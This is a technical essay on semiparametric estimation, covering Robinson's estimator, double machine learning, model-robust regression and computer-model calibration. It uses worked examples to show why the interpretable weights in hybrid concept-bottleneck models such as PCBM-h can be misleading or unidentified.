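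Cui, Lu and Peng (2014), in *Estimation of Partially Linear Regression Model under Partial Consistency Property*, sort the observations by a single variable Z, divide them into groups of I neighbours, and subtract each group's average from X and Y. The group size stays fixed as the sample grows, so the group averages never give an accurate estimate of θ at any point, but the estimate of β is still root-n consistent. Its large-sample variance is I/(I − 1) times that of Robinson's estimator, so it is twice as large with pairs and 11% larger with groups of ten.

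This robustness has limits when Z contains many variables. With standard kernel weights and bandwidth h, Cui and colleagues note that root-n consistency requires

√n × (h⁴ + 1/(nh^q)) → 0

A smaller bandwidth h reduces the first term, which measures blurring, but increases the second, which measures noise. When q is greater than 3, no choice of h makes both terms small enough. Robinson used a higher-order kernel, which gives some observations negative weights so that more of the blurring cancels. This kernel requires smoother functions and tends to make the estimate noisier.

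Robinson tested the estimator on simulated data with β = 1. Each row below uses a different θ, and the first three columns of results use the standard kernel. A bias of 0.1 means the estimates averaged 1.1.

| Variables in Z | θ(Z) | Bias, n = 25 | Bias, n = 50 | Bias, n = 200 | Bias, n = 200, sixth-order kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | −0.121 | −0.070 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| 1 | Z² | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
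| 5 | sum of squares | 0.277 | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.029 |
| 10 | sum of squares | 0.669 | 0.336 | 0.166 | 0.049 |

With one variable in Z, the method worked well even in small samples. With ten variables and 25 observations, the bias was two thirds of the true effect. The estimates also varied far more with ten variables. At n = 200, their standard deviation with the standard kernel was 4.8 times that of a regression that used the correct formula for θ. The sixth-order kernel reduced the bias but raised this ratio to 5.6. Large-sample theory, which predicts a ratio close to 1, was inaccurate at these sample sizes. The CLIP embedding in the CIFAR experiments had 1,024 features, far too many for kernel regression.

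### Why a plug-in estimate is biased

Modern machine-learning methods can handle many more variables than kernel regression, provided the function has structure they can exploit. They rely on regularisation, which uses penalties or other limits to keep the fitted function simple. This makes predictions more stable but introduces systematic error. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) analyses how this error affects the estimate of β.

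Their starting point is the obvious approach: learn an estimate θ̂, subtract it from Y, and regress the remainder on X. This plug-in estimate is

β̂ = ΣX(Y − θ̂(Z)) / ΣX²

Substituting the model for Y gives

β̂ − β = ΣXU / ΣX² + ΣX(θ(Z) − θ̂(Z)) / ΣX²

The first term is ordinary random error and averages to zero. The second is the learner's error weighted by X, and it generally does not average to zero if X depends on Z.

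Consider an example in which Z is one standardised variable, β = 1 and θ(Z) = 3Z. Let X = Z + V, where V is independent of Z and has a variance of 1. Suppose that regularisation shrinks every learned function by 10%, so that θ̂(Z) = 2.7Z. Subtracting it from Y leaves 0.3Z behind. Since X is correlated with Z, the regression attributes part of this leftover to X, and the estimate is

1 + 0.3 × E[XZ] / E[X²] = 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 1.15

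The double-residual method does better with learners that are just as poor. The true E[X|Z] is Z, and the learner returns 0.9Z. The true E[Y|Z] is 4Z, and the learner returns 3.6Z. The residuals are therefore

X̃ = V + 0.1Z

Ỹ = V + 0.4Z + U

Regressing Ỹ on X̃ gives 1.04/1.01, or about 1.03. The bias has fallen from 0.15 to 0.03 because the errors left in the two residuals affect the estimate only through their product.

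Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The true θ was a smooth function of a few variables, so it looked easy to learn. The plug-in estimates were still badly biased, but the corrected estimates from the same simulated data were centred on the true value.

### An equation insensitive to small errors

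Chernozhukov and colleagues built a general method on this idea, called double machine learning because it involves two prediction problems, one for Y and one for X. The plug-in and double-residual estimates both solve an equation that sets an average to zero, but they differ in how that average responds to errors in the learned functions.

The plug-in estimate solves

E[(Y − θ(Z) − Xβ)X] = 0

If the learned θ is off by a small amount Δ(Z), the left side changes by −E[Δ(Z)X]. This is generally nonzero when X and Z are related, so β has to change to compensate.

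Write ℓ(Z) for E[Y|Z] and m(Z) for E[X|Z]. The double-residual estimate solves

E[(Y − ℓ(Z) − β(X − m(Z))) × (X − m(Z))] = 0

An error of Δ(Z) in ℓ changes the left side by −E[Δ(Z)(X − m(Z))], which is zero because X − m(Z) averages zero at every value of Z. A small error in m has no first-order effect either, since each first-order term it adds is a function of Z times a residual that averages zero given Z. Only squares and products of errors remain. This property is called Neyman orthogonality.

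Suppose n = 10,000, so a root-n estimate has random error of about 1/√n = 0.01. A learned function whose error shrinks like n^(−1/4) is off by about 0.1. In the plug-in estimate, that error would be much larger than the random error, but the orthogonal estimate involves the product of two such errors, which is about 0.01. The usual requirement is therefore that both learned functions converge somewhat faster than n^(−1/4), which is much less demanding than root-n.

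### Cross-fitting

Orthogonality does not protect against overfitting. A flexible learner tends to pull its prediction for each training observation toward that observation's own outcome. Suppose that it absorbs a tenth of what θ leaves unexplained:

θ̂(Z) = θ(Z) + 0.1 × (Xβ + U)

Subtracting this from Y leaves 0.9 × (Xβ + U). Regressing that on X, or on the residual of X, gives about 0.9β, because the learner has removed part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that this can ruin the estimate even if the fraction removed shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

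Cross-fitting avoids the problem by never using an observation to train the functions that later adjust it:

1. Divide the data at random into several parts, often called folds.
2. For each fold, learn E[Y|Z] and E[X|Z] from all the other folds.
3. Use these functions to compute the residuals for the fold left out.
4. Pool the residuals from every fold and regress Ỹ on X̃.

Every observation contributes to the final regression, so the split does not reduce precision in large samples. If the learned functions are accurate enough, a researcher can compute a standard error for β as if those functions were known. The held-out residuals show how well each learner predicts, and those for X also show how much variation remains for estimating β.

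Ahrens and colleagues isolated the effect of overfitting in a simulation of a related problem. A learner first predicts X from 200 variables, only six of which matter, and the researcher then uses the prediction to estimate the effect of X. All the methods solved orthogonal equations. With boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and no cross-fitting, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true effect in all 1,000 runs. With cross-fitting, the intervals contained it in 96% of runs.

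In a survey revised in February 2026, Ahrens and colleagues describe limits on what the method can guarantee. No known learner reaches the n^(−1/4) rate for a function of many variables that has no simplifying structure. Proofs that particular learners converge fast enough often require special tuning and do not cover software run with its default settings. Recent theory shows that some tree-based methods can fail to converge at individual points.

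They also re-estimated a model of MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Here Y is the logarithm of the time a job takes to fill, X is the logarithm of the pay, and Z includes the text of the job description. Different learners, all reasonable choices, gave values of β that differed enough to change the economic conclusion. The example resembles a concept model because Z includes unstructured text. It suggests that researchers who partial out an embedding should try several learners before trusting the coefficient.

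### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is a class such as malignant or benign, the linear term and the unknown function add up on the logit scale:

P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = G(Xβ + θ(Z))

With G as the usual conversion from a logit to a probability, this is a generalised partially linear model. The textbook that Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite has a chapter on such models, *Generalized Partial Linear Models* (Härdle, Werwatz and colleagues, 2004). Müller, who co-wrote the textbook, also describes the method in a guide to the accompanying software, *An Introduction to the Estimation of GPLMs and Data Examples* (2014).

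A single subtraction no longer removes θ, because θ is now inside the curved function G. The method described by Müller therefore works in rounds. Each round replaces the label y with an adjusted outcome on the logit scale:

adjusted outcome = s + (y − p) / [p(1 − p)]

Here s is the current logit and p is the current probability. A benign lesion with a logit of 1.1 has p = 0.75 and y = 0, so its adjusted outcome is 1.1 − 4.0 = −2.9. The method then partials Z out of both X and the adjusted outcome, weighting each observation by p(1 − p), and regresses one set of residuals on the other. The new β and θ give new logits for the next round, and this repeats until the estimates converge.

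Härdle, Liang and Gao describe an application to rats exposed to a flame retardant. The outcome was whether a rat had a particular bile-duct lesion when it died. Log dose, initial weight and cage height had linear effects, while age at death had an unknown smooth effect. The analysis fitted separate models to 207 males and 112 females. A reader could interpret the coefficient on log dose without knowing in advance how the risk changed with age.

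Müller also describes backfitting, which alternates between regressing Y − θ̂(Z) on X to update β and smoothing Y − Xβ̂ against Z to update θ, until the estimates converge. For the ordinary partially linear model, the solution's formula is almost identical to the double-residual one. PCBM-h also fits one part to the other's residuals, but it does not then update the first part.

### The target and the nuisance

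Engle and colleagues wanted to estimate the temperature curve. In Robinson's work and in double machine learning, the target is β, and the unknown function is a "nuisance", meaning something a researcher must account for but is not trying to learn. The estimate of θ only has to be good enough to keep the estimate of β accurate, and Cui and colleagues show that this can require very little.

PCBM-h, by contrast, uses its second fit to make accurate predictions, so r itself has to fit well. The statistical guarantees for β apply to a coefficient estimated after partialling Z out of X. PCBM-h never partials the embedding out of the concept scores, so those guarantees do not apply to its weights.

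## What happens when a simple model is fitted first and its errors are modelled afterwards?

Robinson's estimator removes the unknown function before estimating any coefficients. PCBM-h instead fits the interpretable model first, by itself, and then models its errors. Statisticians have also developed methods that use this order, mainly to improve predictions from a formula they only partly trusted.

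### Model-robust regression

Suppose an engineer expects a measurement to follow a parabola but suspects that the formula fails over part of the range. *Model robust regression* (1995), a dissertation by Mays, explains that least squares can give misleading results if the formula is wrong, while a nonparametric smoother makes no use of what the engineer knows.

Two methods combine them. *Asymptotic Results for Model Robust Regression*, a later dissertation, credits the first to Einsporn and Birch and the second to Mays and Birch:

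- First method (MRR1): (1 − λ) × parametric fit + λ × smoothed data
- Second method (MRR2): parametric fit + λ × smoothed residuals

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the penalty strength used earlier. PCBM-h resembles the second method with λ fixed at 1 and a linear function of the embedding in place of the smoother.

A small example shows why Mays and Birch smoothed the residuals. Suppose the true values at three neighbouring points are 6, 10 and 6, without noise, and a parabola fitted to a longer series gives 5, 8 and 5. The smoother averages all three data points to estimate the middle value, which gives 7.33, while the parabola gives 8. Both are too low, so the first method is too low for every λ. The parabola's residuals are 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.33. The second method therefore gives 8 + 1.33λ, which rises to 9.33 at λ = 1.

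λ has to be chosen from the data. One way is to predict each observation from all the others and pick the λ with the smallest squared error. Einsporn found that this gave the smoother too much weight and added a correction for the flexibility of the fit. Mays then modified the correction because it could give the formula too much weight.

*Asymptotic Results for Model Robust Regression* proves that, with a good choice of λ, the combined estimate converges at the best available rate in many settings, whether or not the formula is correct. If the formula is correct, λ can shrink toward zero and remove the smoother's noise. PCBM-h has no such weight, so even when the concepts are complete, only the penalty on r and early stopping limit the noise that r adds.

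### Why a rough guide reduces bias

Hjort and Glad developed a related method in 1995 for estimating a probability density, the curve that describes how often different values occur. They fit a standard curve, such as the normal distribution, and then multiply it by a smooth estimate of the ratio of the true density to that curve. Glad extended this to regression in 1998. The method, known as parametrically guided smoothing, also has an additive form, which is the second method above with λ = 1.

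The guide helps because averaging flattens peaks and fills in valleys. Write m for the true function, g for the guide, and m″ and g″ for their second derivatives, which measure curvature. For a common smoother that fits a straight line to nearby points, the systematic error at x is approximately

without a guide: C × m″(x)

with a guide: C × [m″(x) − g″(x)]

The constant C depends on how widely the smoother averages. A guide with only a few coefficients adds little random error, so it improves the estimate wherever m″ − g″ is smaller in size than m″. The guide needs roughly the right curvature, but its height can be wrong. In the example, the parabola was too low at all three points and still cut the error at the middle point from 2.67 to 0.67.

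A guide that curves the wrong way makes the estimate worse than smoothing the data directly. If the guide gave 8, 4 and 8, the residuals would be −2, 6 and −2, which average 0.67. The estimate would be 4.67, compared with 7.33 from direct smoothing.

### When the first fit makes no difference

Let S stand for the smoothing operation, and suppose that it is linear, so that smoothing a difference gives the difference of the smoothed values. Then

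g + S(y − g) = Sy + (g − Sg)

The term g − Sg is the part of the guide that the smoother cannot reproduce. If the smoother reproduces the guide exactly, this term is zero and the result is the same as smoothing the data without a guide. For instance, a straight-line guide of 4, 5 and 6 leaves residuals of 2, 5 and 0, which average 2.33. Adding the guide's middle value of 5 gives 7.33, which is also the average of the original data.

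The same reasoning applies to an unpenalised PCBM-h under squared loss, whose second stage can reproduce any g that is linear in the embedding. The first stage can improve predictions only if the second stage has a limitation that the first does not share. For example, a local average cannot reproduce a peak, so fitting a parabola first helps. In PCBM-h, the second stage's main limitation is the penalty on r.

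### Boosting

Boosting starts with a simple prediction, fits a small model to its errors, adds that model's output to the prediction, and repeats the process many times on the errors that remain. If each stage recovers 60% of the remaining pattern, the unexplained part falls to 40% after one stage, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. The statistician John Tukey used the two-stage version in the 1970s and called it "twicing".

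For classification, gradient boosting fits each new model to the negative gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy, this is y − p, the same error used to train r in PCBM-h. PCBM-h is therefore like boosting with an interpretable first stage and one large second stage. But users of boosting rarely interpret a single stage, so it doesn't matter to them if later stages reverse part of an earlier one.

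*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses boosting for the residual part of a model for tabular data. Its g is a sum of curves, one for each selected feature, and its r is a set of boosted trees that adds interactions between features. Each round adjusts g while holding the existing trees fixed, then adds a tree, so g keeps changing in response to r and the two are fitted jointly. A penalty on the number of leaves and the size of their values discourages the trees from contributing too much to the prediction.

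### A warning from computer models

Scientists who calibrate computer simulations have studied a similar sum for a different purpose. They often want to learn a physical quantity, such as a rate of heat loss, as well as predict well. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a correction for the simulator's own errors and applied the method to data from a radiation release at Tomsk. Their model, slightly simplified, is

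observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

x is a setting such as time or effort, θ is the unknown physical parameter, and δ is the discrepancy, an unknown function that represents what the simulator leaves out. The method estimates θ and δ together. It gives δ a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. In the standard version, this prior is centred on zero.

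Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, showed with a simple example that this model can predict well while estimating θ wrongly. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the details. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work equals θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. Friction reduces the actual output to

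0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

A regression without a discrepancy term gives the wrong efficiency, and more data shrinks the estimate's uncertainty without correcting the error. With 91 observations at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

Adding δ made the estimate of θ less certain, but the estimate still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of the data were accurate and improved with more data. Beyond that range, more data did not help because it gave no information about δ there.

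The data cannot determine the efficiency, and the arithmetic shows why. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, report an average estimate of 0.535 for this example with 31 observations. The table compares the discrepancy needed at the true efficiency with the one needed at 0.535.

| Effort | Actual work | Simulator at 0.65 | Discrepancy needed | Simulator at 0.535 | Discrepancy needed |
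|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.650 | −0.031 | 0.535 | +0.084 |
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 | −0.118 | 1.070 | +0.112 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 | −0.433 | 2.140 | +0.027 |

Both pairs reproduce the actual work exactly, so a scientist who looked only at the predictions would find nothing wrong with either. At the true efficiency, the discrepancy is negative, as it should be for friction. At an efficiency of 0.535, it is positive throughout the range of the data, which would mean that friction creates work. The prior gives more weight to the second pair because its discrepancies stay close to zero.

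*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) proves that the predictions converge to the truth even though the estimate of the parameter θ can be unreasonable. For noise-free data, the proof bounds the prediction error over all allowed values of θ at once, so it does not require θ to be right.

Better estimates of θ need information from outside the data. O'Hagan describes a prior which requires that friction has no effect at zero effort and that losses grow as effort increases. Li and Xiong compare this with other approaches, using efforts from 0.2 to 4:

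| Method | Estimate, 31 observations | Estimate, 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan, standard prior | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan, prior based on knowledge of friction | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Li and Xiong, discrepancy averages zero at efforts below 1 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

The last method uses the fact that the simulator is most accurate at low effort. When Li and Xiong instead required the discrepancy to average zero over the whole range, the estimate was 0.574. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) still describes the parameter and the discrepancy as inseparable without assumptions about the model's error.

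Fitting the simulator first and the discrepancy second would give a single answer. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) similarly defines the "true" θ as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality. In the machine example, this value is 0.566 for efforts from 0.2 to 4. But it describes the best-fitting line, not the machine's efficiency, and it depends on where the observations lie. With unlimited data, O'Hagan calculates 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2 and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6.

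Freezing g has the same effect in PCBM-h. The weights have definite values because the first fit leaves out r, but they are the best fit to a particular set of training images. If the concepts are incomplete, a different mix of images can produce different weights even when the relationship between image and label is unchanged.

### A readable model with a low-dimensional residual

Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, tried to improve predictions and estimate the readable coefficients properly at the same time. They divide the features into a small readable group, X₁, and a larger group, X₂, that need not be readable. Their model is

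Y = g(X₁; ψ) + r(u) + error, where u = γᵀX₂

The function g, which Sani and colleagues call h, has a known form, such as a weighted sum with coefficients ψ. The weights γ compress X₂ into one or a few combinations u, and r can be any function of u. This makes r much easier to estimate than a function of every feature in X₂.

The estimator looks for values of ψ and γ that make the following average zero:

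E[(A − E[A|u]) × (Y − g(X₁; ψ) − r(u))] = 0

Here A is a list of functions of the features, such as the features themselves and their squares, with one entry per parameter. If g were linear, u were known and A were just X₁, this would be Robinson's estimator.

The equation is doubly robust, meaning that the estimates are consistent if either r or E[A|u] is correct. If r is correct, the second bracket averages to zero for any values of the features, so an error in E[A|u] has no effect. If only E[A|u] is correct, the first bracket averages to zero at every value of u. The error in r depends only on u, so its product with the first bracket also averages to zero.

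Both arguments hold only if g has the correct form, which is a serious limitation for concept models because the readable formula may omit interactions. For example, if the effect of a veil depends on whether streaks are present, a simple weighted sum is wrong even with a good estimate of r.

Wang and colleagues describe this method as building the readable model first and the black box second, but the fitting procedure in Sani and colleagues' paper adjusts both together:

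1. Start ψ from an ordinary linear regression, and γ from a standard method for finding informative combinations of features.
2. Use kernel regression to estimate E[Y|u], E[A|u] and E[g|u], and set r(u) = E[Y|u] − E[g|u].
3. Change ψ and γ to bring the estimating equation closer to zero, then repeat from step 2.

Throughout, no coefficient in ψ may move more than a chosen distance from its starting value. A small limit keeps g close to the original regression, while a larger one gives the model more freedom to improve its predictions.

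Sani and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that followed the model's additive form, with two readable features and six others. In the simplest setting, where r was a sum of two squares, the method's typical prediction error was 1.7. The error was 6.1 for linear regression and 5.0 for a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve to each feature. Random noise alone would give an error of 1. The method's advantage was smaller in most other settings, and the generalised additive model did slightly better in one.

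They then predicted how many hours patients would spend in intensive care after heart surgery. After exclusions, the data covered 5,665 patients. The nine readable features came from the Parsonnet score, an established measure of surgical risk, and included diabetes, dialysis and previous bypass surgery. The other ten included blood transfusions and the level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The residual used a single combination of these ten.

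| Model | Validation error (hours) | Test error (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Generalised additive model | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| Random forest | 57.1 | 54.6 |
| Sani and colleagues' model | 57.8 | 53.7 |

The model had the lowest test error, but it was no better than linear regression on the validation patients. With about 850 patients in each group and one random split, the evidence for an improvement is weak. A second analysis with different features gave a similar test result, 54.3 hours against 56.1 for linear regression.

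Sani and colleagues also point out that the readable coefficients stayed close to those of linear regression. The procedure guarantees much of this agreement, because they limited movement to 0.05. Eight of the nine coefficients differed by less than half an hour. The ninth, for hypertension, appears as +1.8 in one column and −1.9 in the other, probably a misprint given how little the others moved.

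Stable coefficients can still be hard to interpret. The coefficient for dialysis was −22.6 hours, so a clinician who read g alone might conclude that patients on dialysis leave intensive care almost a day sooner. The coefficient may be negative because these patients tend to have high creatinine, which enters the model through the residual r. In that case, r may add back much of the time that g subtracts.

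## What do the interpretable weights mean once a residual is added?

Adding a residual can make a readable weight misleading, as the dialysis coefficient in Sani and colleagues' model suggests. An invented example with a known rule shows exactly how. Suppose that

y = 2c + 3z + noise

Here c is a concept score, such as the strength of a blue-whitish veil, and z is a useful feature missing from the concept list. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the noise is unrelated to either. The figures below assume unlimited data, so they contain no sampling error.

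### Two correct weights for one concept

Regressing y on c alone gives a weight equal to their covariance divided by the variance of c. The covariance is 2 + 3 × 0.5, so the weight is 3.5. The extra 1.5 comes from z. An input one unit higher in c is, on average, half a unit higher in z, which adds 1.5 to the outcome.

The concept model g = 3.5c leaves −1.5c + 3z unexplained, besides the noise. The mean square of this remainder is

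1.5² + 3² − 2 × 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 6.75

This is the excess error, the amount by which g's mean squared error exceeds that of the true rule.

PCBM-h now freezes g and trains r on the embedding h. If h contains both c and z, r learns −1.5c + 3z, and the hybrid becomes

3.5c + (−1.5c + 3z) = 2c + 3z

The excess error falls to zero, while the list of concept weights still shows 3.5.

Both 3.5 and 2 are correct. If two images differ by one unit in c and have the same z, their outcomes differ by 2 on average, and so do the hybrid's predictions. If z is unknown, the expected difference is 3.5. So 3.5 is the best weight for predicting from c alone, and 2 is the effect of c with z held fixed. A reader who takes the displayed 3.5 for the fixed-z effect overstates that effect by 75%.

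The two weights are equal if c and z are uncorrelated. Robinson notes that some experimental designs guarantee this, but says it is rare otherwise, especially with many explanatory variables. Concepts in photographs are not assigned by experiment, so the two weights normally differ.

The weight fitted using c alone also depends on the population. In the next table, the rule is always y = 2c + 3z, and only the correlation between c and z changes.

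| Correlation of c and z | Weight from c alone | What r adds | Effect at fixed z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4c + 3z | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 3z | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5c + 3z | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | −2.7c + 3z | 2 |

In the first row, the displayed weight has the opposite sign to the concept's effect with z held fixed. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore publish weights with opposite signs for the same concept, though both hybrids would predict perfectly.

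Curved relationships cause similar differences, as in O'Hagan's machine example. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that such differences often appear in meta-analyses as unexplained disagreement between studies. With several predictors, they can be almost impossible to diagnose from each study's summary statistics.

The weight from c alone has a precise meaning even when the relationship between c and y is not linear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes a fitted slope as an average of the slopes between pairs of observations. Each pair's slope is the difference in y divided by the difference in c, and pairs further apart in c count for more. On this reading, the weight of 3.5 summarises how outcomes differ between images that differ in c, whatever else differs between them.

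### Refitting in turns

The result changes if r takes only z as input. Sani and colleagues' model resembles this case because it keeps the readable features apart from the others. With g frozen at 3.5c, regressing the remainder on z gives a weight of −1.5 × 0.5 + 3 = 2.25. The hybrid is 3.5c + 2.25z, and its excess error is 1.69, a quarter of 6.75. The prediction now changes by 3.5 when c rises by 1 and z stays fixed, but the outcome changes by only 2. Because r cannot correct g's weight on c, its fitted weight on z is too small.

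Backfitting, the alternating procedure that Müller describes, repairs this by returning to g and refitting each part in turn.

| Step | Weight on c | Weight on z | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit c | 3.5 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Fit z | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| Refit c | 2.375 | 2.25 | 0.42 |
| Refit z | 2.375 | 2.81 | 0.11 |
| Refit c | 2.09 | 2.81 | 0.03 |
| Refit z | 2.09 | 2.95 | 0.01 |

The weights approach 2 and 3. Each step multiplies the excess error by the squared correlation, here 0.25, so four steps are enough to cut it a hundredfold. With a correlation of 0.9, the same reduction takes 22 steps.

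Shalizi (2015) explains in *Additive Models* that backfitting a linear model generally ends at the ordinary least-squares estimate. Solving the equations directly is faster, so few people backfit linear models today, but backfitting is still useful because any step can fit a smooth curve instead. Partialling out also gives a weight of 2 on c, without repeated fitting. Removing z from c leaves c − 0.5z, and removing it from the outcome leaves 2(c − 0.5z) plus noise.

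In *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani give an example with real ozone measurements. Two of their predictors, the height and temperature of the base of an inversion (a layer of warm air above cooler air), were negatively correlated. The fitted curve for height changed once temperature was in the model, and they suggest that height had been acting as a surrogate for temperature. They had deliberately entered height first, and backfitting then needed some rounds to change its curve. PCBM-h stops after one pass, so a concept that acts as a surrogate in the first fit keeps the weight it gained that way.

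### What a penalty moves into the residual

Least squares without a penalty picks the weight w at which the slope of the mean squared error is zero:

−2E[c(y − wc)] = 0

The errors that g leaves are therefore uncorrelated with c. In the example, r reproduces the predictable part of those errors, so it is also uncorrelated with c, even though its formula, −1.5c + 3z, contains c. The first term has a covariance of −1.5 with c and the second has a covariance of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so they cancel. In this limited sense, g already captures everything that a linear function of c can predict.

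Yuksekgonul and colleagues penalise the weights of g in PCBM-h, so they do not fit g this way. The main term of their elastic-net penalty is κ|w|. Adding it to the mean squared error lowers the weight from 3.5 to 3.5 − κ/2, or to zero if κ is 7 or more.

| Penalty κ | g | r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5c | −1.5c + 3z | 2c + 3z |
| 1.4 | 2.8c | −0.8c + 3z | 2c + 3z |
| 3 | 2c | 3z | 2c + 3z |
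| 7 | 0 | 2c + 3z | 2c + 3z |

With κ = 1.4, the residual −0.8c + 3z equals 0.7c + (−1.5c + 3z). The 0.7c is the part that the penalty removed from g, and r now fits it. The displayed weight of 2.8 is neither the best weight for predicting from c alone nor the effect of c at fixed z. At κ = 3 the displayed weight equals the fixed-z effect, but only because the penalty happens to have that strength. At κ = 7 the displayed weight is zero, but the hybrid's predictions depend on c exactly as before, so a zero weight in a sparse g doesn't show that the hybrid ignores the concept.

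*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalised logistic regression to find features that distinguish two classes of text. Because the penalty biases the weights, and the weights also depend on how many features the model includes, the paper does not rank features by a single fit. It uses each feature's median rank across models with between 16 and 256 features. This ranking is steadier, but it no longer measures how much a feature adds to the prediction.

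Refitting a penalised g shrinks its weight further if r can reproduce c. With κ = 1.4, subtracting r from y leaves 2.8c plus noise. The penalty removes another 0.7, so the refitted weight is 2.1, and r absorbs the difference. Further rounds reduce it to 1.4, 0.7 and 0. The predictions stay perfect while the interpretable part disappears. Freezing g after one fit prevents this repeated shrinkage.

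A penalty on r instead pulls the hybrid toward g. Suppose the second fit minimizes the mean squared error plus μ times the sum of r's squared weights. With μ = 1, r becomes −0.3c + 1.2z and the hybrid becomes 3.2c + 1.2z. The hybrid's total weight on c is now 3.2, close to the displayed 3.5, but its excess error rises from zero to 2.52.

### Nothing varies once the embedding is fixed

The effect at fixed z exists in the example because c can vary while z stays the same. A concept score computed from the embedding has no such freedom, so it fails Robinson's condition and the double-residual formula becomes 0/0. As with a price that the weather determines completely, the data fit every possible weight equally well. For any number k,

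2c + 3z = kc + [(2 − k)c + 3z]

If r can take the form in brackets, the predictions give no basis for choosing one k over another. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, says roughly that the readable part of such a model is identified if no different readable part, with a matching change in the network, gives the same loss. The readable part is therefore not identified when a model adds a concept score to an unrestricted function of the same embedding.

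Backfitting doesn't determine a unique split between g and r either, because the result depends on which is fitted first. If g goes first, without penalties, the hybrid equals 2c + 3z after the first pass, so refitting g returns 3.5 again and the procedure stops. If r goes first, it learns 2c + 3z, g gets a weight of zero, and the procedure stops. Buja and colleagues call this kind of dependence between model terms concurvity, and they show that adding any multiple of the ambiguous component to one solution gives another. *Convergence of the backfitting algorithm for additive models* also covers this degenerate case, but convergence doesn't make the solution unique.

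Even a linear residual is enough to cause this problem, as in PCBM-h, where c and r are both linear in h. If the concept score instead passed through a curve, such as a logistic function, while r stayed linear, least squares could determine the weight on c, but only from the curvature. That weight would be trustworthy only if the rest of the relationship were truly linear.

Software for double machine learning may still return an estimate, because its learners are imperfect. Suppose one learner predicts c from h but misses 1% of c, and another predicts y but misses 1% of 2c + 3z. The double-residual estimate is then 3.5. If the second learner misses 2%, the estimate is 7. The estimate is 3.5 times the ratio of the second learner's percentage error to the first's, so it doesn't measure the effect at fixed z.

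A researcher might hope to hold "everything else in the embedding" fixed. But an embedding does not come divided into a concept and everything else:

2c + 3z = 3.5c + 3(z − 0.5c) = −c + 3(z + c)

If the remaining feature is z, the weight on c is 2. If it is z − 0.5c, the weight is 3.5, and if it is z + c, the weight is −1. Combined with c, all three features carry the same information. The 2 has a clear meaning only because the example specifies z in advance. A real embedding with a thousand unnamed features doesn't come with such a choice, so g's weights keep only their meaning from the first fit, as the best penalised weights for predicting the label from the concept scores alone.

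### How researchers handle the same problem in text

Researchers who study the effects of writing meet this problem when they measure a property of a text and then adjust for the whole text. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Adjusting for the full text accounts for topic and writing level, which may affect both tone and response time, but the text also determines the tone, so no text is both polite and rude. Gui and Veitch also warn that if a model is given both the tone and the text, its predictions might not depend on the tone variable, because the tone can be inferred from the text, just as r can recover c from h.

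Their solution assumes that some parts of the text reflect only the tone, while the parts that matter for adjustment do not determine the tone. A neural network predicts response time separately for polite and rude emails. The analysis then adjusts for each email's two predictions, one under each tone, instead of its whole text. This estimates only the effect of tone through the parts of the text that depend on tone alone. In the worked example, the corresponding assumption would be that part of h expresses z but cannot be used to work out c. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the problem, because the hybrid's accuracy is the same whether or not it holds.

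Feldman and colleagues remove information about the property from the embedding, then adjust for what remains. They steered language models to write texts with more or less of a chosen property, then compared the fifth of texts that measured highest on it with the fifth that measured lowest. The original embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to. One of their methods predicts each dimension of the embedding from the group and keeps only the prediction error. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for these cleaned embeddings gave much smaller errors in the estimated effect than adjusting for the originals.

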